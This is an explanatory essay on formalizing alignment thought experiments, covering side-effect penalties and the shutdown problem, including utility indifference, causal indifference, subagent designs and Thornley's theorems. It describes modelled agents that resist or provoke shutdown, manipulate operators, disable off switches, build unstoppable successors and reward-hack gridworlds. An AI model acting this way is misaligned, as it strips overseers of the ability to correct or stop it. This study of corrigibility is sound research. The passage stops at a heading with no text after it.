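# How Formalizing Alignment Thought Experiments Exposes Hidden Underspecification

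## Why thought experiments about AI are turned into formal models

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Much of the field's early thinking relied on thought experiments, such as a machine with an off button, a diamond in a vault with a camera, or a robot crossing a room with a vase in its path. Most of the machines described did not exist, so nobody could test them. Thought experiments let researchers isolate one difficulty and ask what a capable machine would do about it.

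From the mid-2010s, researchers began to rewrite such stories as mathematical models. Each model lists the actions open to the machine, states what it can see, puts a number on each outcome and gives a rule for choosing. Anyone who starts from the same model can work out what the machine does and will get the same answer. But two people may turn the same story into different models, each a fair rendering, and reach opposite conclusions. When that happens, nobody has fully stated the problem yet, which is worth knowing before anyone tries to solve it.

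The history of computer chess shows the difference between a problem that is hard to solve and one that nobody has stated precisely. In 1836, when the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton with a man inside, was causing a sensation, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon wrote down a procedure for perfect play: search every legal continuation to the end of the game. No computer could run it, and it was another 47 years before Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. But the essay *unbounded analysis* points out that Shannon knew what work a chess machine had to do, which Poe did not, and uses this to explain why alignment researchers might study programs that no real computer could run.

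### Four working styles

*MIRI's Approach* describes how the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that has worked on alignment mostly with pen and paper, looks for problems that would remain unsolved even if the challenge were much simpler, for instance if computing power were plentiful and the machine's goal very plain. The test of such work is whether anyone could write the program, given an impossibly large computer. A programmer might, for example, design a chess program around the "ideal goodness" of each move. They could write the code for the board and for reading the opponent's moves, but not the module that computes goodness, because the Greek letter that stood for goodness in the design was a name for something they did not understand.

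A theorist can cheat on this check by assuming away the confusing part, or by putting it into a leftover term and never saying how to compute it. According to *unbounded analysis*, a warning sign of either is that the paper was too easy to write.

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a game that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) devised, in which a builder proposes a way to train a system and a breaker describes a situation where that training might fail. They apply it to a vault whose camera a clever enough system could fool. The builder says what a good result would look like in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad result that the same training could produce instead. The builder may then challenge this counterexample by asking for more details and looking for a contradiction. A single surviving counterexample, however unlikely, is enough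 to reject the proposal because the aim is a method that works in the worst case. Both players leave most details vague, but each must be able to supply them on request, much as a mathematician who writes an informal proof expects to be able to fill in the missing steps.

Spelling out a counterexample in detail sometimes shows that it is impossible. In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes a system that predicts video by simulating the world at the level of atoms, and so never forms the concepts that humans would need to question it. This could not happen because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. But the difficulty returned in a version where the system's model of the world was coarser though still alien. Christiano acknowledges that the overall problem statement is still "incredibly imprecise", and compares it to the early days of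 modern cryptography, when people told stories about how a secret might leak and only gradually arrived at definitions.

A third style uses diagrams of cause and effect, which require some vocabulary to be explained first. The fourth builds the story as a small simulated world. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) does this for eight safety problems, on boards of at most ten cells by ten where an agent moves one cell at a time and collects points. Each world has a reward, which the agent receives, and a performance function, which the agent never sees and which scores what the designer actually wanted. To write the performance function, the designer has to decide what good behaviour is, at least on that board. Leike and colleagues admit that their rules do not necessarily carry over to other versions of the same problem.

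Researchers still use these little worlds. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, presented them as text to language models without telling the models the goal. One result shows why scores need careful interpretation. On the board that tests whether an agent tolerates interruption, Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned about the highest possible hidden score, but it had mistaken the interruption tile for an item to pick up and walked into it.

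Çağatan and Zhao also asked whether scores were bad only because the task was vague. They used a racing board where an agent should complete laps but can collect points by stepping back and forth, and they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96. The Thinking model had reached 48.42 with no instruction, so they concluded that ambiguity was not the main cause. That conclusion may be a little strong, because the one-line instruction closed just over half of the gap between the two models.

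### The basic vocabulary

A *utility function* assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent maximizes the expected value of that number. If coffee is worth 10, tea 4 and nothing 0, the agent prefers a coin toss between coffee and nothing (expected value 5) to a guaranteed cup of tea.

An *observation* is whatever the agent has learned by the time it acts. For example, a thermostat observes the temperature at its own sensor but not in the next room. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for each possible observation, such as "switch the heating on below 18 degrees".

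A *Markov decision process* is the standard model of an agent acting over time. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A robot on a grid fits this description if only its own position and the positions of the boxes affect what happens next. The agent tries to maximize its total reward, which serves as the utility.

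In an ordinary Markov decision process the agent sees the whole state, but in a *partially observable* one some of the state is hidden. For example, in one of Leike and colleagues' worlds, a friend or an enemy keeps a record of the agent's past choices and uses it to decide which of two boxes to put a prize in. The agent sees the boxes but not the record.

A *causal influence diagram* represents the same sort of problem with shapes and arrows. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses squares for decisions, diamonds for utilities and circles for everything else. An arrow into a circle or diamond means causal influence, while an arrow into a square means the agent observes whatever is at the other end before deciding.

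*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a system that chooses posts to show a user and is scored by clicks. In the diagram of this system, one arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and a second route runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks. A designer who wants clicks without manipulation objects only to the second route. With the diagram, the designer can state exactly what is objectionable, which is the change in clicks caused by changed opinions alone.

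*Conditioning* and *intervening*, the last pair of terms, are the easiest to mix up. Conditioning means learning that an event happened, while intervening means making it happen without changing its causes. A low barometer reading is a good reason to expect rain, but pushing the needle down with a finger is not. In a causal model, an intervention sets a variable to a fixed value instead of letting its usual rule determine it. Every other rule stays the same, so the variable's causes don't change. Everitt and colleagues write this as do(X = x), following the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

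An agent that conditions where it should intervene will act like someone who pushes up a barometer's needle to get sunshine. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) encountered this problem in *Corrigibility* while modelling an agent with a shutdown button. They call it "managing the news", a phrase borrowed from a philosopher.

### The test for underspecification

A story is *underspecified* if two models fit it equally well but lead to different verdicts. A model fits if it includes what is in the story and contradicts none of it. People can disagree about whether a given model fits, and many disputes in this field are about that.

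In another example from Everitt and colleagues, a university uses a system to predict applicants' grades and wants accurate predictions that do not treat applicants differently by race. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the education, and the education affects the grade. The best possible predictor can respond to race if it sees the applicant's high school, because a change of race would change the school and therefore the prediction. Without an arrow from the school to the predictor, it cannot respond to race. A story that mentions only the university, the predictor and the wish for fairness fits both versions of the diagram.

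This gap is a *missing detail*, which is easier to close than other kinds of gap because the story needs only one more fact, in this case what the predictor observes.

*Conflicting requirements* leave a gap in a specification when they cannot all be met, or when nobody has ranked them. Soares and colleagues noticed a tension between requiring their agent to keep any new machines it builds obedient to the shutdown button and requiring it to otherwise pursue its ordinary goal. They listed both requirements without specifying how much of the ordinary goal the agent should give up for obedience.

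An *undefined concept* is a key word with no agreed formal meaning. The "goodness" of a chess move was one until Shannon formalized it. A current example comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose researchers would like to detect when a model performs well "for the wrong reasons". ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* reports that no one has yet found a precise mathematical conjecture that captures this idea.

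The fourth source of trouble is the *model artefact*, a result that comes from a simplification in the mathematical model and not from the story. *unbounded analysis* accepts that the difficulty in its own favourite example, agents that reason about their successors by strict logical proof, may be such an artefact, but argues that anyone who thinks probabilistic reasoning would remove it should show how.

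### The robot that must avoid side effects

A designer tells a robot to cross a room and avoid side effects on the way. Everyone understands that the robot should walk around a vase in its path, but that it may break eggs if the task is to make an omelette. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) turns this request into a formula. At every step, the robot receives its task reward minus a penalty, which is a constant times the distance between the actual state of the world and some *baseline* state. With a suitable constant, the penalty for breaking the vase outweighs the small gain from the shortcut, while the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs.

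The formula has a blank in it that the request did not have, or did not seem to have. Distance from what?

The obvious baseline is the world as it was when the robot started. Krakovna and colleagues tried this in a small simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The robot has to reach a certain square, and it can get there equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so a robot penalised for irreversible departures from that state knocks the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating. On a scale where 1 is ideal behaviour and 0 is this interference, robots using either of the two more refined distance measures scored 0, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.8.

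Under a third, cruder measure, based only on how hard it is to get back to the baseline, the robot left the sushi alone, but the penalty did not influence that choice. Nothing the robot does in that restaurant can bring back the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum, whatever the robot did.

Another natural baseline is the world in which the robot had done nothing from the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to interfere. Leike and colleagues had already identified a problem with this baseline in 2017. If doing nothing would lead to a bad outcome, the robot may finish its task and then bring about that outcome anyway.

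To show this, Krakovna and colleagues built a second conveyor belt, carrying a vase that will smash at the end. The robot earns 50 points for taking the vase off. In the baseline, where the robot does nothing, the vase breaks, so the robot is penalized for every step on which the vase survives. It keeps the 50 points whatever happens next, so its best plan is to take the vase off, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt. Robots with several versions of the penalty did this and scored 0, while a robot with no penalty scored 0.98. Some versions avoided the problem by penalizing only irreversible losses. Lifting a vase off a belt is reversible, so the robot wasn't penalized for the rescue and had no reason to undo it.

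The solution was a *stepwise* baseline, which Krakovna and colleagues adapted from Alexander Turner and co-workers. It compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the robot had done nothing instead of its *last* action, so the point of comparison moves along with the robot. The robot is penalized only once for rescuing the vase, when it earns the reward, and it gains nothing by putting the vase back.

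The simplest form of this misses delayed harm. When a robot sets a vase on a moving belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase smashes, the smash is part of the baseline. The full version therefore simulates what would follow from both states if the robot stayed idle, and compares the results. With that addition, every distance measure tested behaved well on both belts.

The distance measure was also unspecified. Krakovna and colleagues tested it on a board from Leike and colleagues' collection, where a box blocks the way to the goal. Pushing the box down into a corner is quick but leaves it stuck. Pushing it sideways takes longer, but the robot can still move it back. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which gives the same board to a language-model agent, lists 45 visible points and 35 hidden ones for pushing the box into the corner,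 and 43 of each for pushing it sideways.

The crude measure failed here under all three baselines. After either push, the robot ends up on the other side of the box and cannot recreate the exact starting arrangement, so it receives the maximum penalty. It would likewise receive the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability*, the measure in the paper's title, instead averages over all states how much harder each has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Pushing the box into a corner puts many more states out of reach than pushing it sideways, so the robot takes the detour.

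In the examples so far, stating the missing details fixed the behaviour. The results were less reassuring when Krakovna and colleagues, using the do-nothing baseline, placed their robots near an off switch that the robots could disable. Under the versions of the two refined measures that penalise only losses of ability, the robots disabled the switch. They left it alone under the versions that penalise any change, but penalising every change also makes a robot worse at bringing about changes people want.

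The other result concerns the phrase "done nothing". In the simulations, it means that the robot stands still for a step. For a robot driving a car along a winding road, it would mean letting go of the wheel, which at any moment would cause a crash. The robot would not be penalized for spilling coffee all over the seats, because the spill would be compared with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that "nothing" should mean something like following the road in this case, but they concede that such a default is hard to define without referring to the task.

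## The shutdown button as a choice between two utility functions

The off switch that Krakovna and colleagues' robots disabled was one of several tests. Three years earlier, Soares and colleagues had built a model devoted entirely to shutdown. Their wider subject was *corrigibility*, or tolerating or assisting correction by the people responsible for the system. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, and an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid it, since it will usually achieve more if it keeps running. Soares and colleagues used a shutdown button because they wanted the smallest problem in which this difficulty appears, though they did not expect anyone to put a literal button on a future machine.

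Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that gives the agent nothing to gain from interfering with its programmers' use of the shutdown button. They objected to simply penalizing acts such as lying to the programmers or blocking access to the button. The agent would still gain from changing the programmers' minds, they argued, so it would search for methods that the penalty's definition of "deception" failed to cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They were also unenthusiastic about making the agent uncertain about its own goal, an approach that other researchers have since developed.

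### Three steps and five requirements

In the model, the agent first takes an action. The programmers then either press the button or leave it alone, and the agent observes whether they pressed it, and possibly other things. Finally, the agent takes a second action, and some of the available second actions count as shutting down. The agent knows how likely each observation is after each first action, so it can predict how its first action will affect the chance that the button is pressed.

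The programmers have two utility functions. The normal one, U_N, describes the agent's job. It is their first attempt at writing down what they want and may be wrong, which is why they would like a button. The shutdown function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five requirements, or "desiderata":

1. If the programmers press the button, U rewards shutting down.
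2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get anyone else to press it.
4. U rewards building other agents, including successors, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

Much of the later work either tries to meet this list or disputes it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) starts from a shorter version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. It drops the ban on causing a shutdown request, because if an agent's actions are about to lead to a catastrophe, it may be fine for the agent to encourage people to shut it down.

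### Why the shutdown payoff is hard to set

The simplest way to combine the two functions is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button and by U_S if somebody does. The designer then has to choose how much shutting down is worth.

Suppose the agent's job is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance that the programmers press the shutdown button. The agent can talk them out of pressing it, which lowers the chance to 10%, or provoke them, which raises it to 90%. Doing either reduces the job's value to 9. The agent's expected utility is as follows.

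| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the programmers alone | Talk them out of pressing | Provoke them into pressing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

With a shutdown payoff of 0, the agent manipulates people into leaving it on, and with a payoff of 20 it manipulates them into switching it off. Soares and colleagues prove that both problems are general. Whenever the agent can give up some utility to make a press less likely, a low enough shutdown payoff makes this worthwhile (Theorem 1), and a high enough payoff makes it worthwhile to give up utility to make a press more likely (Theorem 2). The second result can also be dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might do something terrible so that people will press it.

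In this example, any payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 is safe. The safe range shrinks towards exactly 10 as manipulation gets easier, and a very capable agent might find it very easy.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, found the same kind of balance point in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory gains 2 for each petrol car until the people press a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 for each petrol car. It gains 1 for each electric car, both before and after the press. In each time step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. If it does not lobby, the people press the button at the end of the sixth step. With these values, the agent lobbied for a later press. When Holtman raised the value of an electric car after the press to 2, the agent stopped lobbying,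 and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

### A payoff that adjusts itself

A fixed payoff would not stay right for long. If the agent wins the lottery, it suddenly has more to lose from a shutdown, and after a run of bad luck it would be glad of one. Soares and colleagues therefore used a variation on a technique called *utility indifference*, devised by one of them, Stuart Armstrong. It adds a correction f to the shutdown payoff, which depends on the agent's first action a:

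f(a) = E(U_N | no press; a) − E(U_S | press; a)

E(U_N | no press; a) is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a and then learns that nobody pressed the button. The correction adds this term to make up for the work the agent would have done, and subtracts the utility it expected from shutting down.

If somebody presses the button, the agent expects E(U_S | press; a) + f(a). The two U_S terms cancel, leaving E(U_N | no press; a), which is also what the agent expects if nobody presses. The probability of a press therefore doesn't affect the expected utility of a. In the example above, leaving the programmers alone is now worth 10 and either kind of manipulation is worth 9.

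The agent also shuts down when told to. By the time it chooses its final action, f is a constant, so only U_S affects the choice (Theorem 3). The agent won't give up any U_N merely to change the chance that the button is pressed (Theorem 4). Until it observes whether the button has been pressed, it acts exactly like an agent that cares only about U_N and believes nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

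### The coin and the arm

That last property causes trouble. Soares and colleagues describe an agent whose normal utility is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can either watch the toss or first build a tiny arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

If the agent only watches, learning that nobody pressed the button gives it no information about the coin, so it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

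If the agent builds the arm, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads. Heads is therefore certain given no press, so the agent expects a utility of 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10 and builds the arm.

The arm doesn't affect the coin, but on tails it presses the button, and the correction then gives the agent as much utility as it would have expected without a press, which is now 10. By the same reasoning, the agent would accept far riskier gambles, as long as it could arrange for a press whenever it lost. If there were already an arm that pressed the button on heads, the agent would want to remove it. An agent that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after bad news, so that people would press the button for it. The correction was meant to secure requirements 2 and 3, but both fail.

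Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this and left the details to others. The agent would evaluate each action by intervening to hold the button up, whatever the arm does, instead of conditioning on there being no press. The coin is still fair, so building the arm has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. If the building itself reduces utility at all, the agent doesn't build the arm.

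The instruction "make the agent expect the same with or without a press" doesn't specify which of the two calculations to use, and they lead to opposite conclusions about the arm. Conditioning has another defect, which Holtman ran into when simulating the 2015 correction. The factory agent can often predict with certainty that the people are about to press, and its expectation "given no press" is then undefined, like a division by zero.

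Holtman also simulated an agent that could build the arm and then bet a step's production, making twenty cars if it won and none if it lost. With the 2015 correction, the agent took the bet at every probability of winning that Holtman tried, down to 30%. With Holtman's own correction, it refused below even odds, was indifferent at even odds and accepted above them. Those are sensible betting choices, but the agent still caused a button press when it lost, because the bet was only available with the arm and building the arm used no resources. Holtman proposes letting the agent take the same bet without the arm and making sure that building an arm uses up resources.

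### Successors that nobody can stop

Changing how the agent thinks about the coin does not by itself determine how much it cares about what happens after someone presses the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and must write software for the heavy machinery. With a little extra work, it could make the machinery halt when someone presses the button.

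Suppose the project is worth 100 in normal utility without the halting feature and 99 with it, and that U_S scores a shutdown at 0 if the machinery halts and at minus a million if it carries on. If the machinery can't halt, the correction after a press is 100 + 1,000,000, which cancels the penalty and leaves the agent with 100. With the halting feature, the agent receives 99. It therefore leaves the feature out, however little normal utility this gains and however low U_S scores the runaway machinery (Theorem 6).

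This follows because the correction makes the agent act as a pure U_N maximizer until it sees a press, and a pure U_N maximizer has no use for shutdown machinery. Requirements 4 and 5 therefore conflict, and the word "otherwise" leaves unclear which should take priority. Soares and colleagues warn against putting shutdown above everything, because the agent might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

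*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does rank the requirements. It splits the agent's utility into five parts in strict order, with four safety goals above the ordinary task. This removes the ambiguity in "otherwise", but it also means that no gain in the task, however large, can make up for the slightest loss in a safety goal. In a messy world, where the agent can always make its shutdown a little more certain, the worry about endless rechecking would return.

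### Making the press independent of the agent

Several repairs have the agent plan for a button press that it cannot influence. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call an event "unriggable" if nothing the agent does can change its probability. In their example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands at the door to people old enough to drink. Later it works at the bar, where it gets a reward of 1 for serving somebody with a wristband and −1 for serving somebody without one.

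The robot also loses 1 if a human spot check finds that it got a wristband wrong, and these checks happen 1% of the time. Two-thirds of the people who look under age are under age. Giving a wristband to someone who looks under age therefore leads to a penalty about once in 150 cases and to a sale in nearly all the others, so the robot gives everybody a wristband.

One fix is to reward the robot according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. The robot can't change that, so it goes back to serving only people it believes are adults. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that this fix doesn't work when people want the event to give them real control. An off switch is meant to stop the machine when someone actually presses it, but an agent rewarded this way would respond to whether someone would have pressed it if the agent had behaved in some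 standard way.

Their alternative is to count only drinks served to people a human has checked. The robot cannot influence the customer's age or the choice of whom to check, so it treats all customers as though a human will check them.

Jessica Taylor had already applied a similar trick to the button itself, in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (2016). Imagine a hidden three-sided die that very rarely comes up *a* and equally rarely comes up *b*. When it comes up *a*, an invisible mechanism holds the button up even if someone presses it. When it comes up *b*, the mechanism pushes the button down. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent sees the button but not the die, and its utility function counts only the rare cases, using U_N after *a* and U_S after *b*.

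The agent has no reason to push or guard the button, because doing either has no effect in the cases the agent cares about. The arm in the coin example is worthless to the agent. In effect, the die intervenes on the button.

The construction, known as *causal indifference*, also gives the agent a reason not to create an unstoppable successor. The agent now plans for worlds where the button is pressed, and it would score very badly there if it had such a successor. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) wrote utility indifference, the older version, and causal indifference in the same notation. Their guarantee for utility indifference requires that the agent be able to obey the shutdown order whatever it has done earlier. For causal indifference, it is enough that some first action preserves that ability, because the agent then has a reason to choose that action.

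But Taylor found two new problems. In the cases the agent counts, only the die determines whether the button is pressed, so the agent acts as though people's wish to press it had no effect. If a technician has just decided to shut the agent down, a bookmaker could offer the agent a bet that the button won't be pressed, and the agent would price the bet as though the technician's decision made no difference.

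The other problem is worse. Suppose that people push the button, the button jams, and they resort to bombs. In the worlds where the die came up *a*, the agent has a reason to prevent this and will look for ways to do so, such as psychological manipulation. Taylor noted that telling people not to use bombs when the button fails would be a brittle solution. Taylor traced both problems to the agent ignoring nearly all of the real probability, and was quite unsure whether any version of indifference could avoid this.

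Carey and Everitt add a case in which both kinds of indifference fail. An agent can score higher on its normal goal by manipulating a human operator, who may then fail to ask for a shutdown when one would be best. Under either kind of indifference, the agent manipulates the operator and then obeys whatever order it gets. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, worse than if the agent had shut down. Indifference removes the agent's reason to influence the order for the order's own sake, but the agent may have other reasons to do things that influence it.

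### Two subagents with a veto

*A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) puts the two utility functions into separate subagents. One maximizes U_N and plans as though something will magically hold the button up, while the other maximizes U_S and plans as though something will magically push it down. The whole agent takes a default action unless both subagents agree on another one.

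Each subagent is certain whether the button will be pressed, so each is willing to give the other full control if its own prediction is wrong. When the button is pressed, the shutdown subagent takes over. Before that, it can veto any successor that would resist shutdown, because such a successor would score lower on U_S than the default action.

One commenter on the proposal thought the subagents would still conspire to manipulate the button. The commenter imagined three equally likely situations. The button goes down in the first and stays up in the second, and both subagents get 0 in each. In the third, the agent controls the button, and the outcome is worth 6 to the normal subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent.

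If the two subagents agree to press the button in the third situation, the normal subagent, which conditions on no press, expects a utility of 0. The shutdown subagent, which conditions on a press, expects −3, the average of 0 and −6. If they agree not to press in that situation, the normal subagent expects 3 and the shutdown subagent expects 0. Both do better this way, so they agree not to press.

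The arithmetic is right, but it uses conditioning where the proposal uses an intervention. Under an intervention, neither subagent thinks that the agreement affects the button, and the reader accepted this. The same confusion had arisen nine years earlier with the coin and the arm, and it recurred here even though the proposal had written out the do() notation in full.

Other objections held up better. Several readers noticed that the bad bets were back. One suggested fix was to add a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about making money from the other two, but nobody could say whether this subagent would bring back a motive to influence the button.

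The veto may also block ordinary investment. A reader described an action that costs 1 now and earns 10 in every later step. The shutdown subagent is sure there will be no later steps, so it might veto it. The reply was that this depends on how U_S values the cost, since the two subagents need not measure it the same way. But that reply relies heavily on U_S, which must also rate some action above the default if the default is to do nothing. Otherwise the shutdown subagent will veto everything and the machine will never do any work.

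Neither subagent has a reason to keep people near the button. Both want to know whether it magically moves, so both might prefer to lock it in a vault full of sensors, where people can't reach it. Wentworth and Lorell concede that their agent would not particularly care if it killed its operators as a side effect.

One reader found a loophole when there is more than one chance to press the button. The subagents might agree to build a successor that serves whichever of them is right about the first chance. If nobody presses the button then, which is likely, the successor pursues U_N forever and has a strong incentive to destroy the button. Another reader answered that the basic model has only one chance to press. The proposal also sketches a version with many time steps and a separate subagent for each moment when the first press could come, but the readers did not settle whether that version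 closes the loophole.

### Holtman's factory and the disputed successor

Holtman attributed part of the successor problem to the 2015 model. That model puts the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. Holtman put the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent or anything else might overwrite it. An agent that judges the future by its present reward function will usually avoid changing that function, including the part that governs shutdown. If Holtman is right, the 2015 result comes partly from how the model was set up.

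Holtman also uses a different correction. When the button is pressed, the agent receives the reward it could have gone on to get under its normal reward function, minus what it can now get under the shutdown reward function. With this correction, the factory agent did not lobby at any of the levels of influence shown.

It did behave oddly in other ways. In one run it spent the sixth step upgrading its petrol line, although it knew people were about to press the button and it would never use the upgrade. In another, it let a fault destroy its ability to make electric cars because preventing the fault would have meant giving up one car. Holtman therefore added a sixth requirement, that the agent maintain whatever it needs for a successful shutdown. To enforce it, the agent loses 10,000 whenever the reward it could earn after a press falls below a threshold.

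With this penalty, an agent that could build a second petrol line chose one that obeyed stop signals, whereas without the penalty it had no preference. A line that made only petrol engines would escape the penalty, because the shutdown reward counts finished cars. Holtman expects advanced agents to want controllable helpers anyway, since their own plans may change. Holtman says the agent meets all five original requirements, but the argument for the fourth depends partly on this expectation.

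Holtman found a stranger problem while trying to complete a proof. The correction subtracts the utility a pure shutdown agent could achieve, so the real agent can increase its compensation by building a device that would detect a pure shutdown agent and sabotage that agent's electric car production. The device activates only in the calculation. Holtman calls this "virtual self-sabotage" and gives a revised correction that prevents it.

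Commenters on Wentworth and Lorell's proposal disagreed about whether the design solves the successor problem. A critic argued that the agent acts like a pure maximizer of its normal reward until the button is pressed, and so would prefer successors that ignore the button. A defender pointed to the simulation, in which the agent built the stoppable line. They agreed on a test case in which the agent chooses between a machine that makes petrol cars forever and one that switches to electric cars when the people press the button. The critic was confident that an agent without the penalty would choose the first machine, but less sure that an agent with the penalty would. Nobody posted a result in the thread.

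The two sides seem to have had different machines in mind. Holtman's stoppable line waits for a signal from the main agent. In the correction's imagined future, the main agent keeps its normal goal and never sends the signal, so both kinds of line are worth the same. The critic's machine responds directly to the button. It would switch to electric cars even in the imagined future, where they are worth half as much, so an agent without the penalty should prefer the machine that ignores the button. The penalty should reverse this choice, because a machine that makes petrol cars for ever would keep the shutdown reward below the threshold. If so, both sides were right about their own examples, and the missing detail was where the stop signal comes from.

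A more recent design, from Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), avoids compensation. It lets the agent refuse any order without penalty. It then scores each action by how well the agent would achieve its original goal if it refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile where it may get a shutdown request, but it could detour to a button that disables such requests. Because the scoring assumes the agent will refuse anyway, the detour only wastes time, and the direct route scores higher. The bonus then makes going directly and accepting the request the best choice.

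Refusing is the agent's own action and gives no evidence about a coin. An arm that pressed the button on tails would still leave this agent with an expected 5. Hudson reports that the design meets every requirement on the 2015 list except the fourth, for which there is an extension. But like the agent that reasons by intervention, this agent has no firm reason to avoid interfering with the button when doing so loses it no utility, so the designers must make sure that interference always loses it at least a little.

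### What counts as shutting down

Most of these designs assume that somebody has already written U_S, which Soares and colleagues warned would be hard. A program on a single computer can shut down by saving itself to disk and turning off the power. But an agent halfway through putting up a building may endanger people nearby if it lets go of the heavy machinery at once. If it first takes down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days, and an agent with permission to keep running until everything is safe may interpret that permission broadly.

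The button model leaves the concept of shutdown undefined, using "shutdown" as a label for certain final actions without defining which actions qualify. Carey and Everitt, writing eight years later, found that the question of what should count as shutdown had received little attention. They mention a system that runs an electricity network, where switching it off would be dangerous, and one that has handed its work to other agents, where switching it off would achieve nothing.

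Holtman gives a more everyday example, in which the factory agent starts and subsidizes a hobby club whose members enjoy building petrol engines, which the agent uses in its cars. When people press the button, the agent will presumably stop the subsidy. It is less clear whether the agent should disband the club or stop the members from starting another with their own money.

Holtman suggests that U_S should only have to make the agent promptly accept a new normal goal from authorized people, rather than describe a safe shutdown in advance. Those people could then write the stopping instructions when they press the button, by which time they would know about the half-finished building.

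## Thornley's shutdown theorems and the dispute over their assumptions

Soares and colleagues gave their agent a utility function and had trouble deciding how much utility to assign to shutdown. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, found that removing the utility function, which a trained system may not have, does not help much. Thornley's agents only have to prefer some futures to others, and three theorems suggest that many of them would still interfere with their shutdown button, sometimes making large sacrifices to do so.

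Thornley wants a powerful agent that

1. shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button,
2. doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

This list is shorter than the 2015 one, which also covered successors. Some existing systems meet its conditions easily. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, doesn't represent the fact that people can switch it off, and couldn't stop them if it did. The conditions become difficult to meet for agents that can argue with their operators or copy themselves to another server.

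### Prevent, leave or cause

The theorems begin from what Thornley calls a "shutdown-influencing state", in which the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. Trying to prevent a press makes it less likely than leaving the button alone does, and trying to cause one makes it more likely. What would follow a press, or the absence of one, is the same under all three options, and the agent gives up nothing by interfering.

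Suppose that continuing is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 4. The chance that the shutdown button is pressed is 0.1 if the agent tries to prevent it, 0.5 if it leaves the button alone and 0.9 if it tries to cause it. Trying to prevent the press has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, compared with 7 for leaving the button alone and 4.6 for trying to cause the press, so the agent tries to prevent the press.

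The theorem itself needs no such numbers. It needs six assumptions about how the agent compares *lotteries*, which are spreads of probability over possible futures:

- The agent's preference between two lotteries doesn't depend on which other lotteries are available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it expects to happen next.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to manipulate the button, provided everything else stays the same.
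- If it is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't mind probability moving from one to the other.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a larger chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a smaller one.

Thornley's First Theorem is that an agent of this kind will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the future in which the button stays unpressed, and will reliably try to cause the button to be pressed if it prefers the future in which the button is pressed.

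The proof mostly shows that the agent's choice is simpler than it seems. The agent doesn't care whether it attempted prevention, so shutting down after an attempt is the same to it as shutting down after leaving the button alone. The same goes for staying on. The three options therefore differ only in how they divide probability between two outcomes, "on" and "off". An agent that prefers "on" will choose to prevent, because that makes "on" most likely. Even a very slight preference is enough, since the agent loses nothing by interfering.

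### Why useful agents will have a preference

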